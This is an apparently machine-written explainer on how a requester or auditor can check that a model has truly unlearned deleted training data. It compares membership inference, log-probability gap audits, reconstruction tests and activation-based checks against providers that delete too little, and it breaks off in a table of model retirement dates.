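# Verifying machine unlearning by comparing a model before and after deletion

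## What is a user asking for when a model is told to forget, and who can see what?

Machine unlearning is a group of techniques that change a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer reflects particular items of its training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea, which is older than the name, to work from over two decades ago on support vector machines, a simple type of classifier. Interest grew from about 2016, as the European Union's new data protection law gave individuals a right to demand the erasure of their personal data and researchers began to ask what that right meant for models already trained on it.

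Most of the research since then concerns how to carry out a deletion. Verifying it is a separate problem, and whether the person who asked for the deletion can confirm it depends on what they want confirmed and how much of the model they can see.

### Why deleting the file leaves the model unchanged

Suppose a company receives several thousand hospital discharge summaries, including one for a patient named Ana. The company uses them to fine-tune a language model, which means further training a model that has already been trained on general text. Hospitals now pay to use the fine-tuned model to draft new summaries. Ana asks the company to remove her summary, and the company deletes the file.

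The model stays as it was. During training, the model assigned a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of Ana's summary. The training software then slightly adjusted the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make her text more probable. It did the same for the next patient, and it probably went through the whole collection several times. No single parameter holds Ana's summary. Her record changed the same parameters as everyone else's, and each later change depended on where the earlier ones had left them. A classifier that predicts, for example, which patients will return within a month poses the same problem, with labels in place of tokens.

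Anthropic's help page *How long do you store my data?* says that conversations deleted by Claude users are cleared from back-end storage within 30 days and won't be used in future training. However, the data stays in training runs already in progress and in models Anthropic has already trained.

### What counts as forgetting

The company in the example is the *provider*, and Ana is the *requester*. The *original model* is the model before her request, and the *updated model* is the one the provider presents afterwards. The *forget set* contains the records she asked to have removed, here a single summary, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training records. The standard for success is the *retrained reference*, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure. If A is the training procedure, the original model is A(forget set + retain set) and the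 reference is A(retain set).

For a fine-tuned model, retraining "from the start" means starting from the same general-purpose base model. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, point out that a reference model retrained this way does not show what the base model learned in its earlier training. If Ana's summary had also leaked onto the web and into the base model's training data, retraining the fine-tuned layer would not remove that copy's influence.

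Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the records, so A(retain set) is a distribution of possible models. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define *exact unlearning* as producing an updated model that comes from the same distribution as a retrained one. Providers can achieve this by retraining everything, or by planning ahead with a scheme such as SISA, in which the provider splits the training data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines their outputs. When Ana's request arrives, the provider retrains only the sub-model whose shard held her summary. A provider cannot add SISA to a model that was trained without it.

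*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing model so that it is close to, but not necessarily the same as, the retrained model. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction of the training step on the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce Ana's text. Xu and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which requires the parameters to be close to those of a retrained model, from a weak version, which compares only the outputs.

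Even exact unlearning may deliver less than a requester expects. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might generate a phone number it was never trained on, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They make a similar point about health. A model retrained without Ana's record could still correctly guess her condition by combining what it learned from similar patients with details that a user types in about her.

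Suppression creates the opposite mismatch. It keeps content out of a model's answers, sometimes with a filter that leaves the parameters unchanged. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a service whose stated aim is suppression, since people can use it to ask OpenAI to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. That may be the better remedy for someone worried about what strangers can read, but offering it does not amount to claiming that the model has lost the data.

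### The parties and their incentives

Ana has never used the model. The provider's API customers are hospitals, whose software uses the API to send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Requests from people who don't use the model are ordinary. OpenAI accepts them from people with no ChatGPT account, and Anthropic has a separate procedure for people whose details may be in its training material because they appeared on public websites. Anthropic says it does not link such data to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find one person's information. The forget set is therefore uncertain in these cases.

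The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names three roles in verification: a data owner who requests removal, a model provider who carries it out, and an auditor who evaluates the result. The auditor may be the data owner or a third party acting for users or a regulator. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Fu and Dai, 2024) assumes a longer chain, in which an intermediary collects data from many contributors and supplies it to several model providers under contracts that oblige them to hand over their models. The intermediary receives both the original and the updated model, and contributors rely on it to check the deletion. The other API customers also have an interest in what a check on Ana's deletion would disclose, since some of their own records may be in the retain set.

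A provider has reasons to do unlearning badly. Retraining a large model is expensive and wastes what the provider spent on the earlier version. Thousands of people may ask for deletion at different times, and the provider can batch their requests for only so long. The requested data may also be valuable. A hospital's rarest cases, for example, are the ones whose loss would most harm a diagnostic model. Methods that avoid full retraining can damage the model too. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths on one collection of texts, balancing it with ordinary training on the retained records. At four of the strengths, the forget set became hard to pick out with a standard statistical test, but the model's perplexity on retained records, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, rose at least twelvefold. A provider that sees this damage has a motive to reduce the strength and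 leave more of the data's influence in place.

Zhou, Fu and Dai describe three types of dishonest provider that a verification method should catch. A neglecting provider ignores the deletion request. A lazy one removes only part of the data. A deceiving one keeps the records it was asked to delete and removes the same number of unrelated records from the same class. An honest provider whose approximate method fell short would leave the user in much the same position.

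### Three claims that a requester might want confirmed

A provider that says "We have deleted your data" can mean that the record is gone from storage, that it ran a deletion procedure on the model, or that the model no longer reflects the record. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

No test of the model can verify the storage claim, because a model retrained without Ana's summary behaves the same way whether or not a copy survives on a backup disk. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020), an early attempt to let users check deletion for themselves, Sommer, Song and colleagues note that physical deletion is hard to confirm. They therefore define deletion as exclusion from a particular model's training and leave the provider's other storage out of scope.

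The procedure claim is about what happened on the provider's computers. In the scheme of *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022), the provider updates the model, proves cryptographically that it did so correctly, and gives each requester a further proof that their record is absent from the updated model's training data. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) lists the ways a dishonest server could cheat. The server could skip the unlearning, but it could also carry it out and then keep serving a different model, so the claim is of little use to Ana unless it covers the model the hospitals are using.

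Most people probably have the influence claim in mind. This is a statistical claim that the updated model should behave as a retrained reference would on anything to do with Ana's summary. A provider could run gradient ascent, prove that it ran, and still have a model that assigns her wording a suspiciously high probability. It is also possible that one short, routine summary among thousands changed the model so little that even the original model shows no sign of it, in which case a clean result on the updated model is no evidence that the provider did anything. A referral letter that repeats Ana's summary but was left out of the forget set would also preserve much of the summary's influence.

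### Membership inference and ROC-AUC

Membership inference, the usual tool for testing a record's influence on a model, began as an attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked whether an outsider who has a record could tell if it was in a model's training data. The attack works because models often respond differently to data they were trained on, typically with more confidence. The attackers built imitation models whose training data they knew, then used those models' responses to train another model to distinguish records that were in the training data from records that were not. On hospital discharge data from Texas, they were right more than 70% of the time. Inferring membership is itself a privacy breach, because learning that a patient's record helped train a model for a particular disease can reveal that the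 patient has the disease.

To check a deletion, a requester runs the attack on the updated model and hopes that it fails. In the simplest version, the tester averages the *log-probabilities* of the tokens in Ana's summary. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. The average is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the better the model predicted the text. Any model can easily predict stock phrases, so better tests adjust for difficulty, for example by comparing the score with the base model's.

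Researchers summarise such a test by its *ROC-AUC*, the chance that a random member of one group scores above a random member of another. Suppose three summaries from the training data have average log-probabilities of −1.1, −1.6 and −2.4, and three that the model never saw have −1.9, −2.6 and −3.0. Pairing each training summary with each unseen one gives nine pairs. The first two training summaries score above all three unseen ones, and the third scores above two of them, so the training summary scores higher in eight of the nine pairs and the ROC-AUC is about 0.89. A tie would count as half a pair. A value of 0.5 means no separation, while values near 0 mean strong separation in the reverse order.

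These tests work better on records used in fine-tuning than on records used in initial training. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on the text collection behind their initial training, and found no attack significantly above 0.5 at any size. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.826 across six datasets, against 0.754 for the best earlier method. On Asclepius, a collection of synthetic clinical notes close to Ana's case, *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reached about 0.74 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.77 with a 70-billion one.

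Those figures describe groups, and Ana has one record. With false alarms held to 1%, the window-based method identified only 19.8% of the training records in one of its datasets. Deleted records are also harder to pick out of a large pool when they are rare. Suppose a pool contains 100 deleted summaries and 10,000 others, and a test flags 95 of the deleted ones and 1% of the rest. Of its 195 flags, 100 are wrong. Gulati and Wunder calculated the same effect for their two best detectors of deleted records. Both had a ROC-AUC above 0.99, but with one deleted record per hundred others, only 37% to 79% of their flags would be correct.

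An ROC-AUC near 0.5 on the updated model shows only that one attack score fails to separate the forget set from one comparison group. A stronger attack might still succeed. The choice of comparison group can also determine the result. Gulati and Wunder retrained a model without the forget set, so its ROC-AUC should have been about 0.5, but they measured 0.257 on a benchmark of book excerpts whose comparison books came from a different pool. With unused books from the same pool, it was 0.523.

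### Who can see what

The tests that a person can run depend on access. The table lists the levels from least to most.

| Level of access | What the tester sees | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The text or label that the deployed model returns | Any API customer |
| Probabilities | The deployed model's probability for each label or token | API customers, if the provider releases them |
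| Probabilities from both models | The same figures from the original and updated models | The provider, or an auditor with its cooperation |
| Internal activations | The intermediate values that each model computes on the way to an answer | An auditor running the models in a special environment |
| Full parameters and gradients | Every number in the model, and the direction in which a given record would push each one | The provider, or an auditor with complete copies |

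*Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC of about 0.67 using only a model's answers, without probabilities. That is better than guessing, but weak grounds for accusing a provider. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) compares the two models' activations without access to parameters or gradients, while TruVRF needs gradients. The first two levels are *black-box* access and the last is *white-box* access. Comparing probabilities from two models is still a black-box method, though few outsiders can do it.

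The ranking combines the number of models a tester can reach with how deeply the tester can look into each. A tester could hold every parameter of the updated model and have no access to the original. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than permission, at least for small models. On a single graphics card, Gulati and Wunder's detectors took between 0.03 and 0.22 seconds per record, including 0.07 for the two-model comparison.

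Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, distinguish the provider, which holds both models, from an outsider, who can only query the deployed one. Ana starts with less access than that outsider. To query the model, she would need her own account or a hospital to run queries for her. She would also need the exact text of the summary that the company used.

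## How does comparing the two models work as a test?

Membership inference examines only the updated model, and the requester hopes that it finds nothing. In a comparison test, the tester looks for a change by giving the same records to the original and updated models and measuring how much the responses to the forget set changed. Almost any further training shifts a model's responses to everything, so the tester then checks whether these responses changed more than the responses to retained records.

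Having the original model also shows the tester whether a record had left any measurable trace to remove.

The simplest comparison test needs only the log-probabilities that each model assigns to a text. Another uses a classifier's probabilities, although its calculations need more than those probabilities. The most demanding tests need the values inside both models.

### The log-probability gap

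Tiwary and colleagues work with language models trained on questions and answers. The tester gives each model a question together with the answer from the training data, and records the log-probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. Neither model has to write anything. The tester then calculates the gap, G:

G = average over the answer tokens of [log p(original) − log p(updated)]

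In an example with invented numbers, the original model gives four tokens from Ana's summary log-probabilities of −0.2, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4, and the updated model gives them −2.1, −3.0, −2.4 and −1.9. The differences are 1.9, 2.5, 2.1 and 1.5, so G is 2.0. Because e² is about 7.4, the updated model's probabilities for these tokens are typically about 7.4 times lower than the original's. For four tokens from a retained summary, the differences might be 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, which gives a G of 0.05.

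Both models easily predict a stock phrase such as "the patient was admitted," so it adds almost nothing to G. The test therefore needs no separate adjustment for difficulty.

For a single request, the provider compares G with a calibrated threshold. To evaluate an unlearning method, Tiwary and colleagues calculate G for many records and use ROC-AUC to measure how well it separates the forget set from the retain set. They call this score *auditability*. It depends only on how G ranks the records, so if every forget-set answer had a gap of 0.03 and every retained answer a gap of 0.01, the score would be a perfect 1 even though the model had hardly changed.

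#### Results for eleven unlearning methods

Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on two main benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions and answers about invented authors, with forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. MUSE uses news articles and books, and its forget and retain sets are about the same size.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, nine of the eleven methods had a ROC-AUC above 0.95 at every size of forget set. The exceptions were gradient ascent and CEU, a method that suppresses the correct next token. ROC-AUC was lower on MUSE, averaging 0.846 on news and 0.812 on books, and gradient ascent reached only 0.574 on books.

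These scores are somewhat inflated because Tiwary and colleagues calculated G and three other measures of the difference between the models' predictions, then reported whichever separated the sets best for each method. For GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data, three of the measures gave a ROC-AUC of 1.0 and the fourth gave 0.0, which means it ranked the sets in reverse. A provider that picks the best measure after seeing the results has four chances to pass.

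The scores are more informative alongside how much each model could still recall. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on TOFU. "Content recalled" is the share of the correct answer's content words, excluding those in the question, that appeared in the model's answer. DPO, the method in the last row, trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know".

| Method and size of forget set | Forget-set content recalled | Retain-set content recalled | ROC-AUC |
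|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 1% | 72.5% | 99.2% | 0.983 |
| Gradient ascent, 5% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 0.697 |
| Gradient ascent, 10% | 25.5% | 27.8% | 0.623 |
| DPO, 10% | 6.9% | 97.9% | 1.000 |

Gradient ascent barely changed the model in the 5% run, while in the 10% run it destroyed the knowledge the model was meant to keep along with the rest. Both runs scored poorly, so a low score can mean that the provider did too little or that it damaged everything. The 1% run is more worrying for a requester because its score was nearly perfect, yet the model could still produce almost three quarters of the content it was supposed to have lost.

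Tiwary and colleagues attribute the low scores to training objectives that do not directly constrain the probabilities of forget-set answers. That explanation doesn't fit gradient ascent, which directly lowers those probabilities. The low scores may instead come from their settings. They stopped gradient ascent and CEU after at most two and a half passes through the data because longer training wrecked the model, and their version of gradient ascent had no term to protect the retained records.

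#### Training a model to pass

For methods with low scores, Tiwary and colleagues propose another round of training called GapWiden. It adds a penalty of max(0, 6 − G) for each forget-set answer. In the example above, G is 2.0, so the penalty is 4.0, and training keeps lowering the probability of Ana's text until the gap reaches 6. A second penalty keeps the updated model's probabilities for retained answers close to the original's.

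On MUSE, Tiwary and colleagues applied GapWiden to all eleven methods. With their full procedure, the average ROC-AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.993 for news and from 0.812 to 0.994 for books. This is expected, because GapWiden trains the model on the same gap that the audit measures. The result is also hard to reconcile with the usual standard for deletion, which is to match a retrained reference. The four tokens in the example had an average log-probability of −0.35 in the original model. A gap of 6 would lower the average to −6.35, or a probability of roughly one in 570 per token. A retrained reference would not have been trained on Ana's summary, but it would have been trained on thousands of others, so it would give the ordinary medical phrases in hers a much higher probability. GapWiden therefore rewards a provider for pushing the probabilities below those of the retrained reference.

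The extra training also makes the deletion easier for outsiders to notice. Tiwary and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees only the deployed model's answers and looks for refusals, repetition and other oddities. They measured the attacker's advantage as the distance of the ROC-AUC from 0.5. GapWiden raised this advantage from 0.11 to 0.26 for CEU and tripled it to 0.30 for gradient ascent.

Their remedy, GapVeil, changes how the deployed system produces its answers:

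1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system scores the draft with both models, using the audit measure. If the score is below the threshold, the user receives the draft.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the system bans the draft's content words and the original model tries again, up to three times.
4. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the lowest score.

With GapVeil, the attacker's advantage ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 across all eleven methods, compared with 0.10 to 0.37 without it. The answers look natural but can be false. When asked whether an invented author, Hina Ameen, held a teaching post, the original model correctly placed her at the University of Karachi, while the system with GapVeil replied that she had no ties to any educational institution. The filter can also block correct answers about retained data. On MUSE news, where the retained and deleted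 data overlap in names and subjects, the average score for retained knowledge fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

For a requester, the larger problem is that the original model is still in service. It was trained partly on Ana's record and writes every draft, while the updated model acts only as a detector. This is suppression, as described earlier, with an unlearned model as the filter. The audit would compare the two models and could report near-perfect separation while the hospitals' answers still came from the model trained on Ana's data.

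The provider also runs the whole test, selecting the retained records and setting the threshold. Anyone who could get log-probabilities for a chosen text from both models could repeat the calculation, but users may not have that access. Tiwary and colleagues define auditability as whether the provider can produce evidence, and Ana would have to trust the resulting number.

### Reconstructing the deleted record from changed predictions

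A classifier outputs one probability for each possible label, so its output is shorter than a language model's. *TAPE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that the person requesting deletion would run on an image classifier. The test uses the *posterior difference*, which is the original model's probabilities minus the updated model's. If the original model gives an image probabilities of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 for three labels, and the updated model gives it 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11, the posterior difference is 0.21, −0.13 and −0.08.

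The difference between the two models' outputs on a single image provides little information, so the user queries both models with many images, including those to be deleted, and joins the differences into one list. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the user held 250 images, or 0.5% of the training data, so the list had 2,500 numbers. The idea is that removing a particular image changes the model's predictions in a characteristic pattern, and that a neural network can learn to work backwards from the pattern to the image.

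The test has five steps:

1. Before requesting deletion, the user queries the original model with the whole collection and saves the probabilities.
2. After the provider reports that it has finished, the user repeats the queries on the updated model and subtracts.
3. The user builds a *shadow model* for each image in the collection, which estimates what the original model would have become without that image. The differences between the original and the shadow models serve as practice examples, because the user knows which image caused each one.
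4. The user trains a *reconstructor* on these examples. It takes a posterior difference as input and produces an image.
5. The user gives the reconstructor the real difference and compares the resulting image with the deleted one. A second network, the *verifier*, then decides whether the two match.

Training a separate shadow model for every image would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use an approximation. If the full training set has n images and the user wants to remove m of them, then

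shadow parameters = original parameters + [1/(n − m)] × (sum of the loss gradients for the removed images)

The loss gradient for an image is the direction of parameter change that makes the model's prediction for that image worse. Each shadow model is therefore the original model after one very small step of gradient ascent.

#### What the user would have to hold

Wang and colleagues say their test suits a user with only black-box access. In an appendix, they assume that the user can query the model and receive probabilities, owns a small local dataset, knows which unlearning algorithm the provider uses, and can build a model with the same architecture. They suggest that the user could find the architecture using a known type of attack that infers a model's settings from its outputs.

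These assumptions don't give the user everything the formula for shadow models requires. The formula starts from the original model's parameters and uses gradients calculated at those parameters. A user who can only submit queries has neither, even if they know the architecture. They could perhaps train a substitute model and calculate the gradients from that, but the published algorithm uses the original trained model. As written, TAPE needs white-box access to the original model and black-box access to the updated one.

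The user does not need to keep a copy of the original model for the first two steps, but has to query it and save the answers before the deletion, because it is too late to start checking once the provider has replaced the model.

#### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues report a *verifiability* of 97.44% on CIFAR-10 when the provider deleted 20 images by retraining with SISA. They report 84.40% on STL-10, which has fewer but larger photographs, when the provider deleted two images. The whole test took 113 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 673 seconds for another method that plants marked images before the original training.

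Verifiability is the share of deleted images for which the verifier answers "match". It does not count how often the verifier wrongly answers "match" for images that are still in the training data, so a verifier that always answered "match" would score 100%. The training algorithm also takes the verifier's examples of correct matches from the same deleted images that Wang and colleagues then use to score it.

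The STL-10 result suggests that this matters. Cosine similarity between the reconstructed and deleted images, which is 1 when two images have the same pattern, was 0.973 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.174 on STL-10. The reconstructor had largely failed on STL-10, yet the verifier still reported a match 84.40% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result is better evidence because the posterior difference there clearly contained information about the deleted images. That information also makes the difference a privacy risk when someone else has it.

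Deleting several images at once mixes their effects in the difference between the two models, so Wang and colleagues split that difference according to each image's estimated influence. Without this step, the reconstructions became much worse as soon as the request covered more than one image. Wang and colleagues also have the user alter the images slightly before requesting deletion, so that unlearning them leaves a clearer pattern. In practice, though, a provider that searches its training data for exact copies of the altered images might not find any.

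In one experiment, Wang and colleagues left the unaltered originals in the training set and asked for the removal of the altered versions. When the alterations were small, the test gave nearly the same result whether or not the provider had removed anything. The same problem would arise if a referral letter that repeated Ana's summary stayed in the training set.

### Measuring changes inside the models

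The provider controls the answers its models return, and could change them without changing much else. Because of this concern, Zhou and colleagues' *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* proposes Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), a method that examines the models' activations.

The tester runs both models in an environment that shows the activations but not the parameters, gradients or training logs. The tester also needs the forget set, an equal number of retained records as controls, and a reference set. Zhou and colleagues assume that the environment reports the submitted model's activations faithfully. Their method does not address whether the provider has tampered with the reporting or whether the submitted model is the one that customers use.

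#### Four measures of change

At a given layer, each record produces a list of activations in the original model and another in the updated model. RUV compares the lists in four ways:

- *Activation route shift* measures how far the set of active units has changed, and how far the set of the 10% most strongly activated units has changed.
- *Representation shift* is the cosine distance between the two lists. It is 0 if they point in the same direction, and grows as they diverge.
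- *Neighbourhood persistence gap* measures how many of the record's ten nearest neighbours in the reference set have changed. If six neighbours stay and four are replaced, the two sets share six of fourteen distinct records, and the gap is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.
- *Manifold rank drop* measures whether the record still fits among reference records with the same label. The tester ranks its similarity to the closest of them against the same figure for other reference records. A fall from the 80th to the 35th percentile gives a drop of 0.45.

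Zhou and colleagues use four measures because unlearning methods alter models in different ways. In their experiments, the change in neighbours was the best single measure, but it was correct for only 84.8% of requests to delete individual images, against 95.7% for all four together. For a request to remove a whole class, such as every photograph of one person, they use the last layer before the classifier, while for individual images they use all the earlier blocks of layers. When they used only the last layer for individual images, accuracy fell to 74.2%.

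#### Controls and the threshold

For each measure, the tester subtracts the average change in the controls from the average change in the forget set. When individual records are deleted, the controls come from the same classes as those records, so a general change in how the model treats dogs, for example, affects both groups and largely cancels out. Without this comparison, the test's accuracy on individual images fell from 95.7% to 77.4%.

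A difference between the two groups could still arise by chance. To estimate how large such a difference might be, the tester pools the records, randomly reassigns the labels "forget" and "control", and recalculates all four measures. After repeating this 1,000 times, the tester can express each real difference as a number of standard deviations from the average random difference.

The decision depends on the second largest of the four results. If they are 3.1, 2.4, 0.6 and −0.2, the test statistic is 2.4. The tester also finds the second largest result in each of the 1,000 random versions and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. If the threshold is 1.1, the deletion passes. Results of 3.1, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 would fail, because only one measure is above the threshold. Under this rule, a single odd measurement can't decide the outcome, and an unlearning method doesn't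 have to affect all four measures to pass.

The test could never confirm the deletion of Ana's record alone. With one deleted record and one control, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so even a very large change can't be significant at the 5% level. Using many controls for each deleted record might solve this, but Zhou and colleagues fix the two groups at the same size. Their main deletion requests for individual images covered 10% of the training data, or 5,000 images on CIFAR-10.

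#### Results and partial deletion

RUV correctly accepted an average of 98.9% of class deletions and 94.9% of deletions of individual images across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, including full retraining and SISA. Zhou and colleagues ran TAPE on the same models, and its averages were 5.8 and 5.1 percentage points lower, respectively.

A requester needs the test to reject false claims of deletion as well as accept genuine deletions. Zhou and colleagues therefore also submitted models from providers that had done only part of the deletion, or something else entirely. The table combines two of their experiments.

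| What the provider did | Class requests accepted | Individual-image requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Removed all the requested images | 99.6% | 96.1% |
| Removed three quarters of them | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| Removed a quarter of them | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Retrained without removing any | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Removed the same number of other images | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Continued training on all the data | 1.1% | 5.3% |
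| Trained further on the requested images | 3.2% | 7.1% |

RUV is good at catching a provider that ignores the request or deletes the wrong records. It is much weaker against a lazy provider, which deletes only some of the requested records. A provider that failed to delete a quarter of the requested images would still pass most of the time. If Ana's record were in that quarter, the result would mislead her, because RUV tests the forget set as a group and doesn't show whether each record was deleted.

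All of these experiments used image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models, such as the one that drafts discharge summaries, for later work.

#### Using gradients as well

TruVRF, the test that Zhou and colleagues designed for data intermediaries, goes further and requires complete copies of both models.

The test measures *model sensitivity*. The tester briefly trains a copy of the model on images from one class, records how far each parameter moves, divides each movement by the learning rate (which controls the size of training steps), and adds up the absolute values. A parameter that moves from 0.500 to 0.497 at a learning rate of 0.01 adds 0.3 to the total. Zhou and colleagues found that the fewer examples of a class a model has seen, the more its parameters move when it trains on that class again. Deleting a contributor's dog photographs should therefore increase the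 model's sensitivity to dogs.

TruVRF has a separate check for each type of dishonest provider described earlier:

- To catch one that ignores the request, the tester compares the two models' sensitivity to every class. The class that the contributor wanted removed should stand out.
- To catch one that deletes only part of the data, the tester estimates how much is gone. The tester trains shadow models on 100, 200, 300 and more dog photographs and measures how sensitivity changes with each step. If every 100 fewer photographs add 0.3, and the real models differ by 0.9, the provider removed about 300.
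- To catch one that deletes other images of the same class, the tester compares the updated model's sensitivity to the requested images with its sensitivity to images it never saw. The two should be close if the provider removed the right ones.

The last check relies mainly on the updated model, so it resembles membership inference that uses gradients instead of probabilities. Zhou and colleagues report average accuracy above 90% for the first and third checks, and estimates of the deleted volume that were off by 4.8% to 8.2%. The volume check could help with the partial deletions that RUV often accepts, but it requires the tester to do a series of extra training runs and estimates only how many images are gone.

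TruVRF was no more accurate than RUV in a comparison by RUV's developers, even though TruVRF had full access. On deletions of individual images, TruVRF accepted 75.5% to 91.8% of genuine cases, depending on the dataset and unlearning method, while RUV accepted 93.2% to 96.3%. On a small image classifier, a TruVRF check took 91.2 seconds and an RUV check took 4.37 seconds.

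## Would an ordinary user ever have both models?

Every comparison test needs responses from both models, and researchers disagree about whether anyone outside the provider can get them.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, think that ordinary users can often access both models. They describe a common way of selling access to a model, in which a developer uploads it to a hosting company and customers send it inputs through an API. When the developer carries out a deletion, the hosting company replaces the model with the updated one. A customer who submits the same inputs before and after the replacement has had black-box access to both. Hu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to find out what kind of data the developer removed, but someone checking a deletion could use the same access.

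Gulati and Wunder, by contrast, write that a model's owner or a regulator may have both versions, but an ordinary API user does not. They present their own two-model test as an authorised audit.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two sides assume different access to the models. Hu and colleagues' customer has access to one model and then the other, and keeps only the answers, while Gulati and Wunder's auditor has both at once and can calculate how well each predicts any record. A user can make the comparison only through the API, by querying it before and after the deletion, possibly months apart, and can't query the first model again to fix a mistake.

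### Saving answers before the request

Ana decides when to send her deletion request, so she could first ask a hospital to put some questions to the model and save the answers. The hospital could then repeat the questions once the provider reports that the deletion is finished. She would need no help from the provider. TAPE, the reconstruction test for image classifiers, starts the same way.

Ana would need foresight, though, and most people probably wouldn't think about evidence until the provider had replied. She also has to choose good questions the first time. If she asks about her diagnosis and later realises that her rare combination of drugs would have been a better test, she can no longer ask the original model about it.

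Another difficulty is that the tests described earlier compare the forget set with retained records, and Ana doesn't have other patients' discharge summaries. She could invent some, but the model never trained on those, so she would learn only how the update affected unfamiliar text. A hospital that had supplied many of the records could do better if it knew which ones the provider had used.

If the API returns only text, chance also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model's responses involve some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Comparing one answer saved before the deletion with one saved afterwards therefore proves very little.

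More answers help, but how many Ana needs depends on how often the original model revealed her details. Suppose a hospital enters the opening lines of her summary, and the original model continues with her drug combination in 30% of attempts. If the combination never appears in 20 attempts after the deletion, the result is convincing, because an unchanged model would leave it out of all 20 only about 0.08% of the time (0.7²⁰). If the original rate was 5%, an unchanged model would leave it out of all 20 answers 36% of the time. Ana would need 59 answers in a row without the combination to bring that figure below 5%, and she would have needed many attempts before the deletion to estimate the original rate.

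Testers could once reduce this variation with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The large providers are withdrawing it. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. Google deprecated the same three settings in July 2026. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to leave temperature out unless they have switched the model's reasoning off, which can't be done in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

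### Whether the API returns log-probabilities

Log-probabilities would avoid most of this trouble, because a model gives nearly the same values each time it receives the same text, but they have also become harder to get.

This can happen quickly, as it did at Google. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google's cloud platform would return the log-probability of each token a Gemini model chose and of the most likely alternatives. About a year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why newer models returned no log-probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was intended, and that Google no longer returned them for its 3.X models. Users can no longer get them by switching back to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Since December 1, 2026, Google has sent requests for that model to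 Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

A provider can also stop returning log-probabilities between the measurements before and after deletion. In another forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests for log-probabilities had worked until that day and then started to produce an error. A user who had saved the original model's log-probabilities the day before would have had no later ones to compare them with.

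OpenAI applies the same rule to log-probabilities as to temperature. Developers can get them from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, but not from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Reasoning would spoil the comparison anyway, because the probability of each word in the answer depends on the intermediate steps the model writes first, and those steps vary from one attempt to the next.

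Anthropic offers an interface for software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

Providers that return log-probabilities usually return them for the tokens the model generates, whereas calculating the gap G requires the log-probability of every token in Ana's summary. A tester could work around this by submitting the summary up to a given token, requesting one more token, and looking for the actual next token among the listed alternatives. A 400-token summary would take 400 requests before the deletion and another 400 after it.

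The result would be incomplete. Suppose the API lists only the five most likely tokens. The original model gives the next word, "metoprolol", a log-probability of −0.3. After the update, the word is no longer listed, and the fifth token has a log-probability of −5.0. The word's log-probability can't be higher than that, so it has fallen by at least 4.7, which is useful evidence. But if the word is missing from both lists, the tester learns nothing about how its log-probability changed. Chat models are harder to test this way because they may comment on the summary instead of continuing it.

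### Old versions under their own names

Ana wouldn't need to plan ahead if the provider kept the original model available under a dated name alongside the updated one. OpenAI has done something like this for ordinary releases, and still serves two versions of GPT-4o, dated August and November 2024. But providers eventually retire old versions, and the table shows how much notice they give customers. The dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Releasebot, and the rest come from the companies' own pages.

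| Model | Announcement | Last date | Later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | Not accepted |
| GPT-4o | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | Not accepted |
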